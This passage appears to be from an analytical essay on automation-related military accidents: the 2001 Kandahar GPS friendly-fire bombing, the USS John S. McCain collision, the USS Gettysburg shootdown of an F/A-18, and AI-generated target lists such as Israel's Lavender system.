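On 5 December 2001, American Special Forces soldiers were at Showali Kowt, a village about ten miles from Kandahar, with Afghan fighters led by Hamid Karzai, who became Afghanistan's interim leader later that day. Taliban fighters still held ridges across the river, and an American commander asked for air strikes. At about 9.30 a.m. a B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound bomb, which landed among the Americans and their allies.

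The weapon was a Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), an ordinary bomb with a tail kit that uses the Global Positioning System (GPS) to steer it to coordinates entered by the crew. Its safety depends on those coordinates being correct. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire* gives its expected accuracy as 13 metres and reports that friendly troops should be at least a quarter of a mile away.

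The most detailed explanation of the coordinates is in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002), a Washington Post article that relies on one unnamed senior defence official. An Air Force controller on the ground had just used a portable receiver, which soldiers called a "plugger", to work out the Taliban position in degrees, minutes and seconds for a Navy F/A-18. The B-52 crew needed decimal degrees, so he did a second calculation and recorded the result. The battery then died, and when he replaced it, the receiver came back on showing its own location. He called in those coordinates as the target.

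The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, which also cites unnamed defence officials, agrees on the main points. In its version, the controller changed the batteries, failed to re-enter the target's position, and then radioed the coordinates to the bomber.

### A navigation default in a targeting job

For navigation, it makes sense for the receiver to start up showing its own position. A soldier who switches on a receiver usually wants to know where he is, and that is the only position the device can find from the satellites without his input. If the receiver loses power on a march and restarts showing its position, the soldier can carry on.

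A controller calling in a bomb needs the enemy's coordinates, which he can calculate by adding the enemy's distance and direction to his own coordinates. If a power cut erases the result and the receiver returns to his own position, the screen still shows a latitude and longitude in the same format, but using them would direct the bomb at him.

The two positions can look alike. If, to use invented figures, the controller is at latitude 31.8000 degrees and the enemy is one kilometre due north, the target's latitude is 31.8090, which differs in a single digit. He could have checked the position against his earlier calculation for the F/A-18, but that would have read 31° 48′ 32″, and he would have had to convert it first. The change of format therefore added work and made the mistake harder to spot.

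Earlier in the same battle, the Americans had used a method more likely to expose such a mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times, they marked Taliban positions at night with infrared pointers that the pilot of an AC-130 gunship could see through night-vision goggles, so soldiers and aircrew were looking at the same spot. The B-52 crew received only coordinates, and their bomb did not require them to see the target. An error in the coordinates could therefore guide the bomb to the wrong hillside, when in the past it might only have sent a pilot to look there.

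The receiver's default was correct for navigation but dangerous for directing a bomb, which fits the idea of a mismatch. The press accounts do not explain why the designers chose this default or whether they expected controllers to use the receiver for targeting. They also do not describe the screen in detail, so it may have labelled the coordinates as the receiver's own position, in which case the controller overlooked a warning.

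### What the official account adds

Official statements confirm the strike but do not explain how the coordinates went wrong. At a briefing that day, recorded in CNN's *U.S. CENTCOM Holds Press Conference* (2001), a Central Command spokesman could not say whether anyone on the ground had called for the bomb. According to *Defense Department Report, December 5*, Pentagon officials said a JDAM from a B-52 had exploded about 100 metres from American and opposition forces.

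When Loeb's article appeared in March 2002, Central Command declined to comment because its investigation had not cleared review. A few days later the Pentagon published findings on ten accidents of the war. It attributed some to American communications and procedural errors and left others under review, Jelinek (2002) reported for the Associated Press. She does not say whether the Kandahar bombing was among the ten. The story of the battery therefore comes from anonymous officials, although two newspapers published accounts that agree on the central point.

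The Los Angeles Times notes that the controller survived and found no record that he was wounded. If the bomb fell within 13 metres of the receiver's position, he could hardly have been holding the receiver at the time. He may have moved after reading out the coordinates, or someone may have rounded them (a thousandth of a degree of latitude is about 111 metres). Neither newspaper explains the discrepancy. Time's much later article *The Curse of Friendly Fire* says the restarted receiver itself transmitted the aim point to the bomber. The earlier accounts, which are more credible on this point, say a man read out the coordinates, so a person could still have caught the error.

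The number of Afghan dead is also disputed. The Pentagon first announced five and then six, while Karzai's brother and one of Karzai's bodyguards put the figure at about 25. A Central Command spokesman said he had no reason to challenge the higher number.

The official Loeb quoted called the error "an understandable mistake under the stress of operations" and saw no violation of procedure, but thought it showed a serious training problem. Army reviewers had also called faults in the Patriot training problems, and those faults often went unfixed. The label is more accurate here, because a controller who knew about the default could have checked the number. But he would have had to remember the default during a battle, with a bomber approaching. If the receiver had left the target blank after losing power, he would have had to enter it again.

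### An error out of sight and an error on the screen

The error at Dhahran was in a number inside the computer, and nothing in GAO's account suggests that any display showed it, so being more alert would not have helped the crew notice it. They could have protected themselves only by following a rule about running time, and the people with the data to write that rule were in Huntsville.

The controller near Kandahar had the wrong coordinates on the screen in front of him. They looked normal because they were for a real position, accurately measured and in the format the bomber crew had requested. He could have caught the error by carefully checking the coordinates against a map, or by displaying the receiver's own position and seeing that the two were the same.

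Restarting the Patriot would have made it accurate again by clearing the accumulated time, but restarting the GPS receiver replaced the target's position with the controller's own. A general habit of restarting equipment would therefore have protected the crew at Dhahran but not the men at Showali Kowt. The Patriot crew needed to know how many hours the system could run before it lost a Scud, and the controller needed to know what the receiver would show after its battery died.

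## USS John S. McCain, 2017: steering by touch screen

The earlier cases involved systems for finding, identifying or hitting targets, but the same kind of error can occur in ordinary seamanship. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait when its helmsman reported that he could not steer. The steering was working, but control had passed to the station beside his, and neither he nor the sailor there realised it. About three minutes later the destroyer turned across the tanker's path, and ten sailors died in the collision.

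### One ship, several places to steer from

The McCain's Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS), built by Northrop Grumman, had replaced its older steering controls with touch screens and a wheel, and linked them to radar and digital charts. According to Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, the Navy wanted the system partly to reduce the number of sailors needed on the bridge. A destroyer's bridge could hold a dozen or more, but with the IBNS as few as three could navigate the ship. A destroyer first sailed with the system in 2011, and the McCain received it in 2016, before any other ship in the 7th Fleet, which operates in the western Pacific.

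The helmsman and a second sailor, the lee helmsman, sit side by side at the ship's control console. The helmsman can control both steering and speed, or the lee helmsman can take over speed. Sailors can also steer from two other stations on the bridge and from aft steering, an auxiliary station near the stern.

The destroyer has two propeller shafts, each with its own throttle. On the McCain, each throttle was a slider on a touch screen. When the throttles are linked, or "ganged", moving one slider changes the speed of both shafts. When they are separate, a sailor has to move both sliders to slow the ship.

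In computer-assisted mode, steering passes from one station to another only after sailors at both press a button. In backup manual mode, the software continuously offers steering to every other station, and a sailor at any of them can take it without the helmsman's agreement. This makes sense in battle, because sailors elsewhere can take over at once if a missile destroys the bridge.

The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, used backup manual mode for a different reason. He felt it gave him more direct control. The system had produced alerts 63 times that August, mostly about steering, and most had been quick to clear. His superiors had waived the requirement to carry a specialist technician, and the crew usually responded to problems by rebooting. Sanchez had talked to two other captains, and all three thought the automated functions were too complex for crowded water. At about 04:36, after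 another false alarm, he ordered the helmsman to switch to backup manual mode.

Parasuraman and Riley would call this disuse. The order also removed the two-button check on transfers, a danger that Miller and colleagues say neither Sanchez nor the Navy clearly understood. The Patriot commanders who put their launchers on standby in 2003 had made a similar mistake. Their precaution against the automation gave an ordinary order a dangerous new effect.

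### From the order to the collision

According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, dated October 2017, Sanchez saw at about 05:19 that the helmsman was struggling to hold his course while adjusting the speed. The helmsman had taken the wheel a few minutes earlier so that another sailor could eat, and he had steered the ship alone only six times before. Sanchez ordered him to keep the steering and pass speed control to the lee helm. Nobody had mentioned such a change at the previous day's navigation briefing, and the crew had seldom practised it.

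At 05:20:39 the lee helm station took control of the steering. The helmsman had been holding the rudder one to four degrees to the right to counter a current. The rudder moved to the centre, and the ship began to swing left.

Nobody has established which action caused the transfer. Three sailors at the console denied touching anything that could have caused it. Navy and civilian investigators ruled out a malfunction because the system's digital logs recorded none. The most likely remaining explanation was an unintended action by one of the crew.

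The boatswain's mate, who supervised both men, was meanwhile transferring the speed controls between stations through a drop-down menu, one shaft at a time. He had transferred the port shaft when the helmsman, who had tried the wheel and felt no response, called out a loss of steering. The boatswain's mate stopped to announce the emergency over the intercom. The starboard shaft was not transferred until about 05:22:04, and by then the throttles were no longer ganged, or linked to move together. A second later Sanchez ordered the ship slowed to 10 knots, but the lee helmsman slowed only the port shaft, and the starboard propeller kept turning the ship to the left.

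The Navy's timeline shows how the turn developed:

| Time | Station with steering | Ordered shaft speed, port / starboard (rpm) | Course (degrees) | Rate of left turn (degrees per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05:21 | Lee helm | 87 / 87 | 228.7 | 0.26 |
| 05:22:04 | Lee helm | 87 / 87 | 216.1 | 0.25 |
| 05:22:40 | Lee helm | 44 / 87 | 204.4 | 0.41 |
| 05:23:06 | Aft steering | 32 / 87 | 192 | 0.5 |
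| 05:23:24 | Helm | matched, for 5 knots | 182.8 | 0.54 |
| 05:23:44 | Aft steering | matched, for 5 knots | 177 | 0.04 |

Judging by the figures, the lost steering mattered about as much as the throttle mistake, which Miller and colleagues blame for driving the McCain into the tanker's path. The ship had swung some 14 degrees from its intended course of 230 before anyone slowed a shaft. The uneven thrust then increased the rate of turn by more than half.

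When aft steering took over at 05:23:01, it added to the turn because its console was set to 33 degrees left rudder, which the sailor there had not checked first. In both transfers, the rudder apparently moved to the new station's setting instead of staying where it was. The GPS receiver near Kandahar had a similar flaw and replaced the value in use with its own default. If the lee helm had kept the helmsman's few degrees of right rudder, the ship would have stayed close to its course while the crew worked out what had happened.

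The helm and aft steering each had a large red emergency override button that brought control to the station where it was pressed, but many of the crew believed it always sent control to aft steering. According to Miller and colleagues, a sailor in aft steering pressed his button, and then someone on the bridge, meaning to help, pressed the one at the helm and took control away again. Aft steering regained it at 05:23:27.

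A rudder order of 15 degrees right had almost stopped the destroyer's swing by 05:23:44. Fourteen seconds later the tanker's bow struck the destroyer's port side and opened a hole 28 feet across. All ten sailors who died had been in one sleeping compartment below the waterline, which probably flooded in less than a minute. Another 48 sailors were injured.

### What the screens showed

The helmsman's and lee helmsman's displays both named the station in control of steering, but in a small box of green text only a little larger than ordinary word-processor type. A helmsman whose wheel stops working has more reason to suspect a breakdown than to check which station has control, especially on a ship with dozens of recent steering alerts. Turning a wheel that no longer has control is what engineers call a mode error, an action that would be right in one state of a system but has a different effect,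 or none, in its actual state.

Sanchez remembered staring in confusion at the rudder indicator, which correctly read zero while the ship was swinging left. It did not show that the propellers were pushing unequally. The throttle display did, but according to the Navy nobody on the bridge was aware of the mismatch. Another small checkbox ganged the throttles. The lee helmsman remembered ticking it, but the investigators found that the shafts had gone on working separately.

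The Navy's technical manual for the console would not have helped the crew much. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* explains that the manual did not fully describe how to divide steering and speed between stations in backup manual mode, and did not mention the ganging button. ProPublica's reporters built a replica of the console from the manual, photographs and interviews, and had to ask a former Navy technician and a McCain sailor how the menus worked. Some of the ship's settings that night are unknown, so the replica is better evidence of the console's layout than of exactly what each man saw.

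At about 05:20, supervisors reported that the display showing the positions broadcast by other ships was so cluttered that it was "useless".

### The Navy's explanation and the safety board's

In its public summary, the US Navy attributed the collision mainly to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance". The full report criticises Sanchez in particular. His navigator, operations officer and second in command had advised him to call the sea and anchor detail, a larger team with specialised ship-handling skills, before the ship entered the busy channel. He scheduled it for 06:00 instead. The Navy thought the collision would have been unlikely if he had called the team in time.

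That is a serious criticism, but the Navy's other findings weaken it. The Navy also found that nobody on the bridge watch, including the captain, had proper training in operating the console after a loss of steering. The larger team would have included a master helmsman and a qualified lee helmsman, who might have done better, but the officer responsible for the ship's training standards did not understand how to transfer steering between consoles either. Sanchez also had a reason to wait, since he wanted to let his sailors sleep for another hour.

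The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, put more of the responsibility on the Navy as an organisation. Its *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It lists the use of backup manual mode and the crew's failure to follow the emergency procedure for lost steering as contributing factors.

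The board made 27 findings, which PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* reprints. It found that the touch-screen system "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision." The written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations, so the crew had no adequate procedure to follow for this. The board also found that the bridge crew, especially the lee helmsman, were acutely fatigued. It judged that pressing the override at the control console as soon as the helmsman reported the problem would probably have prevented the collision.

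Still, the board did not include the screens in its statement of probable cause. Its finding on Navy oversight covered procedures, training and fatigue, but not how the Navy came to buy and approve such a console.

The Navy's engineers were meanwhile reaching conclusions closer to the board's. The Navy's wider review of its 2017 accidents, which Miller and colleagues quote, referred to "known vulnerabilities" in the way the IBNS shifted steering and thrust. New instructions to all destroyers warned of inadvertent transfers and required captains using the system to have one sailor steer and another control the speed, as Sanchez had ordered. Naval Technology reports that the NTSB recommended keeping these ships in computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, whereas Sanchez had chosen backup manual mode. Dividing the work was therefore sound, but it was dangerous to do it in that mode, close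 to other ships, with sailors who had hardly practised it.

Some evidence weighs against blaming the console too heavily. Other destroyers had used the IBNS for years without a major accident. Two months before the McCain's collision, USS Fitzgerald, a 7th Fleet destroyer without the IBNS, had hit a container ship off Japan, and seven of its sailors died. The Navy found failures of training, seamanship and command on both ships, so a fleet in that condition could have had collisions with any kind of controls. But the Fitzgerald's officer in charge misjudged the traffic and manoeuvred too late, whereas the McCain's crew lost track of which station was steering. The McCain crew's error could hardly have taken the same form without a system that let control move silently from one screen to another.

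### The crew and the waters the console assumed

The Navy has not published the operating concept behind the console, but the design implies one in which operators know the menus and can calmly transfer control, check the result and correct any error. The Navy also expected to need fewer operators.

The McCain's lee helmsman and boatswain's mate were on loan from USS Antietam, a cruiser under repair after running aground, which had no Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS). The chief petty officer in charge of training had received at most an hour of instruction. He cleared the borrowed sailors without the proper course because the ship was busy and they had already qualified on the Antietam. Even experience on another destroyer with IBNS might not have been enough, because Northrop Grumman kept changing the system and the controls differed from ship to ship.

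The strait was equally unsuitable, with more than 200 vessels passing through it each day. At 05:21 the tanker was 582 yards away, a distance the McCain covered in less than a minute at its speed of 18.6 knots. Aft steering took over 142 seconds after the unnoticed transfer. If the nearest ship had been five nautical miles ahead, the McCain would have needed about 16 minutes to reach it, and the same confusion would probably have sent the ship off course without causing a collision. The heavy traffic left almost no time to recover from the wrong transfer, though it did not make that error more likely.

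The expected reduction in crew had helped to justify the system. After the accident, that reduction was also smaller, because a captain who must put a second sailor on the speed controls whenever he uses the system needs more crew than expected.

### The return to physical throttles

In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on its destroyers. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw shipbuilding programmes, said the throttles had been the most common request in surveys of the fleet. He called the touch-screen design "overly complex" and explained that no particular Navy specification governed bridge layout, so shipbuilders decided much of it. Another admiral said of the touch screens, "we did it because we could", according to Marketplace's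 *For US Navy destroyers, old controls might be safer than new tech* (2019).

Physical throttles would have helped with the second error on the McCain. The NTSB report, as quoted by Task & Purpose, says that they give "both immediate and tactile feedback", so a sailor can see and feel that one is further forward than the other. They would not have prevented the first error, because a throttle does not show that the wheel has lost control of the rudder. Correcting that depends on the software, the display and the choice of mode. The Navy also planned to simplify the touch screens and to put information such as the ship's heading in the same place on every screen, which should help sailors who move between ships.

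The work has been slow. The Navy planned the first installation on an in-service destroyer, USS Ramage, for the summer of 2020. In late 2019 it expected to spend seven years, or until around the end of 2026, fitting the new controls to newly built destroyers and 32 existing ones. HigherGov's *Surface Combatant HM&E*, a summary of a Navy budget line from early 2026, still lists physical throttles among the items to be funded, along with a change to government-owned software for steering and propulsion. The Navy does not appear to have published a count of the ships it has converted. The McCain returned to operations in June 2020, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision*.

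## USS Gettysburg, 2024: trusting identification that had failed

In November 2024, Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University compared the US Army's use of Patriot with the US Navy's use of Aegis. The two systems offer nearly the same choice of manual and automatic modes, so if soldiers and sailors rely on them differently, the difference probably comes more from the services than from the machines.

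Kahn and colleagues concluded that the Army had biased its crews towards the system, while the Navy had biased its crews towards the human. The Army made automatic engagement the default and drilled soldiers in routines. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors share the job of identifying a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The Navy warns them in training material that parts of Aegis may fail, and makes them responsible for the result. On this view, an organisation can create or restrain automation bias through training, doctrine and certification, with much the same equipment.

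The study's comparison is stronger on the Army than on the Navy. Its account of Navy culture relies heavily on a 1991 training manual, which shows what the Navy wanted sailors to think but can't show how much a crew in 2024 trusted its screens. Its main Navy case is the Vincennes, whose crew overlooked correct data in 1988. About a month after the study appeared, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighters over the Red Sea and destroyed one. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the Navy's investigators found that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, a failing the study had associated with the Army.

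### The night of 21 December

The Gettysburg directed air defence for the Harry S. Truman carrier strike group. The group had come to the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, an Iranian-backed force in Yemen that had been attacking ships there for about a year. On 4 December 2025 the Navy released a 152-page report on the shootdown with many of its conclusions blacked out. The times here come from Air Force Times, which seems to give them all in GMT. It was already 22 December in the Red Sea when the cruiser fired.

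At about 5 p.m., the Truman launched the group's first strikes on Houthi positions. The Gettysburg had not helped plan them. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air defence brief, but the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it and some units never received it. Sailors in the cruiser's combat information centre did not understand when the aircraft would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

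The ship lost Link 16, the data link over which ships and aircraft exchange positions and identities, at about 6 p.m. and regained it just after 9. Meanwhile, the Houthis struck back sooner than the crew had expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official said in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the group against further attacks. The reassignment surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

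As the jets flew back to the carrier, a new watch took over in the Gettysburg's combat information centre. The cruiser reduced the coverage of its main air search radar to land its own helicopter, and restored it only shortly before firing. The E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft that could have filled the gap, had a radar fault. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers aboard the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, although several were still in the air. The ship's screens showed two of them, both F/A-18F Super Hornets, as "unknown", and the watch took them for Houthi cruise missiles.

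The cruiser fired two SM-2 missiles between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft and was approaching the carrier to land. Its pilot thought the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards the jet. Both aviators ejected before it hit, and a rescue crew recovered them. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the second crew saw the explosion and then another missile turning towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burnt out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

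### Why the watch thought identification was working

The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly, though both had been failing for weeks. Several watchstanders told them about frequent IFF trouble, and Business Insider reports that the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system early in the deployment.

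The crew did not properly report the failures up the chain of command, and the strike group did little about those it knew of. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new watch took over without learning that the IFF was malfunctioning. The faults also came and went, so a sailor who had seen good replies on one watch had some reason to expect them on the next.

The watch had better reason to trust Link 16. If the published times all use the same clock, the link had been back for more than two hours when the cruiser fired, so the three-hour outage cannot by itself explain the error. But some messages may still fail to get through after a link is restored. The investigators also listed a problem with PPLI, the Link 16 message in which an aircraft reports its own position and identity.

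The IFF system failed in several ways, some of which would have been hard to notice. At times the display showed "stale" replies that lagged behind the aircraft. A jet flying at 300 knots covers five nautical miles in a minute, so even a slightly old reply can appear well away from its track. At other times the display omitted replies in Mode 5, an encrypted form of IFF that only friendly forces can answer. The system also failed to match IFF replies with tracks in the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. In all these cases, a friendly jet could answer correctly and still appear on the screen as a track with no reply. A cruise missile also appears this way because it carries no transponder.

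How much a missing reply should worry a crew depends on whether its own equipment works. Let *r* be the chance that a friendly aircraft's reply reaches the operator when the ship's IFF is working, and *h* the chance that it is working. Assume that a broken system shows no replies and that an enemy missile never sends one. Then

*odds of a friend after silence = odds before × (1 − hr)*.

The next table uses invented figures, with *r* assumed to be 98 per cent and other evidence to favour a friend by 10 to 1 before the interrogation.

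| Chance that the ship's IFF is working | Chance that a silent contact is friendly |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 54 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 84 per cent |
| 0 per cent | 91 per cent |

A crew that is certain its IFF is working should conclude that the silent contact is probably hostile, but if it allows a one-in-ten chance that the IFF has failed, the contact is slightly more likely to be friendly than hostile. Nothing on the Gettysburg's display led the new watch to allow for that failure.

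Telling the watch about the IFF fault might not have been enough. Because observers on the ship thought that every friendly aircraft had landed, the odds that a contact was friendly were far below 10 to 1 before the interrogation. If the watch put those odds at 1 to 20, it would have given the contact only about a 5 per cent chance of being friendly, even if it ignored the IFF completely. The watch needed to know both that the IFF was unreliable and that jets were still in the air.

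An IFF fault on a ship is also more dangerous than one on an aircraft, because it can make every friendly aircraft nearby appear not to respond, and several unresponsive contacts look like a raid. The RAF Tornado that a Patriot shot down in 2003 probably had a failed power supply, which would have stopped only that aircraft from responding. A ship's crew can check for a fault by interrogating an aircraft it already knows to be friendly, though the check might miss an intermittent fault.

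The Patriot's software had classified friendly aircraft as missiles, whereas the Gettysburg's screens showed the jets as "unknown", which was accurate but incomplete. It was the watch who concluded that the jets were cruise missiles. They had just fought off real ones, and a jet coming in to land on a carrier flies low toward the ships, as an anti-ship missile would. "Unknown" can mean either that the system checked a contact and found no sign that it was friendly, or that the check failed. The watch assumed the first, but the check had failed.

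### A retired captain's account

About nine months before the Navy released its report, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, published his own explanation, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, on Station HYPO. He relied on unnamed people who knew parts of the story. According to Eyer, the Navy had rushed out the Aegis program that handles IFF and had not told the ship about its faults. On the night of the incident, he wrote, the program delayed Mode 5 replies, PPLI messages and reports from the sailors who identify aircraft by their radar emissions.

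In his account, two people on the cruiser had identified the jet correctly. One received a valid IFF reply before the helicopter landed. The ship then lost track of the jet while its radar coverage was reduced, and when the jet reappeared on radar, an operator labelled it an incoming missile. The second sailor recognised the jet's radar and reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, but the report got stuck in the computer. On the carrier, someone announced over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough to be heard above the noise.

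Eyer also wrote that Aegis automatically challenges a target before launch and will not fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. This interlock depends on the same equipment as the operator's display, so if a fault delays or loses the reply, the operator's check fails too and the interlock allows the shot. He added that while the group was under attack, its ships were expected to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under such a rule, the crew is authorized to fire on a friendly aircraft if a fault removes its replies.

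The parts of the report that journalists have quoted confirm the helicopter landing and the trouble with IFF, PPLI and CEC, but not the stuck report or the claim that the Navy had hidden serious faults from the crew. Officials later acknowledged a software fault that affected IFF on many ships, which makes Eyer's central claim more plausible.

### The captain's decision and the missing backup

The investigators judged that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available to him. They wrote that earlier actions and decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. He had "low situational awareness", and his team could not help him regain it. The investigators listed the deficient IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances, but concluded that he could have understood and mitigated the problems with the equipment and his crew's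 proficiency.

They also spread the blame more widely. People across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. But they did not provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague is about to make a mistake. The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly, but does not list them. Speed may have been one, since a jet slows down to land.

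Given this finding, automation bias describes the Gettysburg better than the Vincennes. Evidence against the missile theory was available, but people who trusted their identification systems did not weigh it. The investigators, however, already knew what the contacts were. Evidence scattered among several ships, on consoles watched by different people, can look sufficient once it is gathered into one report.

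The first sign of trouble on the carrier came at 11.25 p.m., when the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a supposed enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer overseeing the battle for the group gave no order to hold or cease fire, Air Force Times reports. Aboard the Gettysburg, people either ignored calls to cease fire or did not hear them.

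The investigators thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. That was a demanding standard, because the Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute. In that time the admiral would have had to hear of the first launch, recognise the mistake and get an order to the cruiser. Navy groups use what Eyer calls "command by negation", in which a subordinate commander acts on his own authority unless the admiral overrules him. The operator of a Patriot in automatic mode is in a similar position to the admiral.

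The crew had also had little practice working with the people who might have corrected them. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It had rejoined the group in the Red Sea three days before the incident. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships on the US East Coast had cut a ten-day group exercise to two. "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration," one strike group official told the investigators. The official explained that with so few days, the crews ticked off each event and moved on without repeating those that had not worked.

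Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the responsibility. When he signed off the investigation, he wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and proficiency. The Gettysburg had both faulty IFF and a crew that hardly knew the air wing. Either problem might have seemed tolerable alone, since a well-practised crew can work around faulty IFF, and working IFF can protect a less practised crew.

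Hodges left the ship in January 2025, after what The Washington Times calls a standard two-year tour. The Navy says it held people accountable but has withheld their names and details of any punishment.

### A fault across the fleet

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little training with the group, no forceful backup on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention IFF. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, although the same article describes the malfunctions in the IFF and the Hawkeye's radar. A software fault is not mechanical in the ordinary sense, but it can hide a friendly aircraft as effectively as a broken antenna can.

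Officials were more forthcoming when they briefed reporters on the day of the release. The War Zone quotes one as saying that the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". More than 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and the Navy had found faults in Aegis software that posed some risk to their crews. It had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting such deficiencies, and was still correcting them in December 2025. It had also started 15 training initiatives, and a new Office of Warfighting Advantage was to make sure that future training included lessons from accidents.

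The admission weakens the case against Hodges and his crew, because they did not write the software and could not have repaired it. But other ships had the same fault and did not shoot down their own aircraft, so the fault alone was not enough. On the Gettysburg it coincided with a poorly understood return plan, a change of watch, reduced radar coverage and a group whose members had hardly worked together.

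### How much was mismatch

A mismatch between operating concept and mission explains less of this shootdown than of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Engineers designed Aegis to defend a fleet at sea against air and missile attack, and the Gettysburg was doing something close to that. The Red Sea is narrower than the open ocean, but the investigators did not blame the shootdown on airliners or a nearby coast. The crew of a cruiser with the same software fault could have made the same mistake in the middle of the Atlantic if jets had been returning to their carrier during a missile attack.

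Broken equipment explains more of the error. A working IFF system would probably have identified both jets, whatever the watch believed about the return plan. The loss of a valid IFF reply would be a fault in any mission, unlike the Patriot's broad classification criteria, which engineers had chosen for a different threat, and programmers can correct the IFF fault without changing how the Navy fights.

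There was still a mismatch, in the crew and its connections. The concept of carrier-group air defence assumes that the cruiser's crew knows the air wing's plan, has practised with its pilots and can identify an aircraft in several ways, so that one source covers for another. If four such sources each failed independently on one night in ten, all four would fail together on only one night in 10,000. But the Gettysburg's sources were not independent, because IFF and PPLI both relied on the ship's troubled data systems, and if Eyer is right, a single program was holding up messages from both. The crew could not rely on the return plan either, because the ship had been absent from the group and from the planning.

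Better training would have helped most with this second part of the problem. A crew that had spent ten days exercising with the Truman's air wing might have recognised the pattern of a late return, or known whom to ask. It would also have had more chances to discover that its IFF was unreliable before anyone was firing missiles. But training cannot restore a missing IFF reply, and the software corrections fix only faults that engineers have found. Neither remedy alone would ensure that the next watch knew a source of identification had stopped working. The system would have to display its own failures, or the outgoing watch would have to report them at every handover.

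## Target lists produced with AI

In the shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and 2024, crews had to judge an object that seemed to be coming towards them, and its speed limited how long they could take. When software proposes targets for a planned bombing campaign, commanders mostly set the time limit by deciding how many targets they want each day and how many people will check them. The Israeli military in Gaza and the US military in Iran have both used software to help find and prepare targets quickly. Both say that people make the decisions, so the dispute is about how much checking those people do.

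### From scattered records to a list

The software first joins records, such as phone data, drone video and old intelligence files, that seem to concern the same person or place. A join can be wrong even when each record was once right, for example because a phone may have a new user. To find people, a model compares each person with known members of an armed group and scores the resemblance. To find objects, a computer-vision model searches images and draws a labeled box around anything that looks like a launcher or a vehicle. Candidates above a chosen score go to a reviewer. If the reviewer approves a candidate, officers choose a weapon and schedule the strike.

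Commanders control much of the operating concept through a few settings. The score threshold determines the length of the list, and lowering it usually makes the list less accurate, because the added candidates resemble the known examples less closely. Commanders also accept some rate of error, openly or by default, and the number of targets they demand from each reviewer limits the time for each check. The information shown to reviewers matters as much as the time, because someone who sees only a name and a score can accept or reject the software's judgement but cannot test it. Commanders can change these settings overnight without a design review, because the software itself stays the same.

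### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, described a system called Lavender that the Israeli army had used to mark people for bombing. Their investigation, which AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces in part, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers said Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 lists features that could raise such a score, including changing phones every few months and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

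In earlier wars the Israeli army had marked only a few dozen senior commanders for killing at home, and an officer had to cross-check the evidence against each one. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army abruptly extended this to every member of Hamas's military wing, far too many people for the old procedure. The AI system Lavender had until then been an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and judged 90 per cent of the marks correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people.

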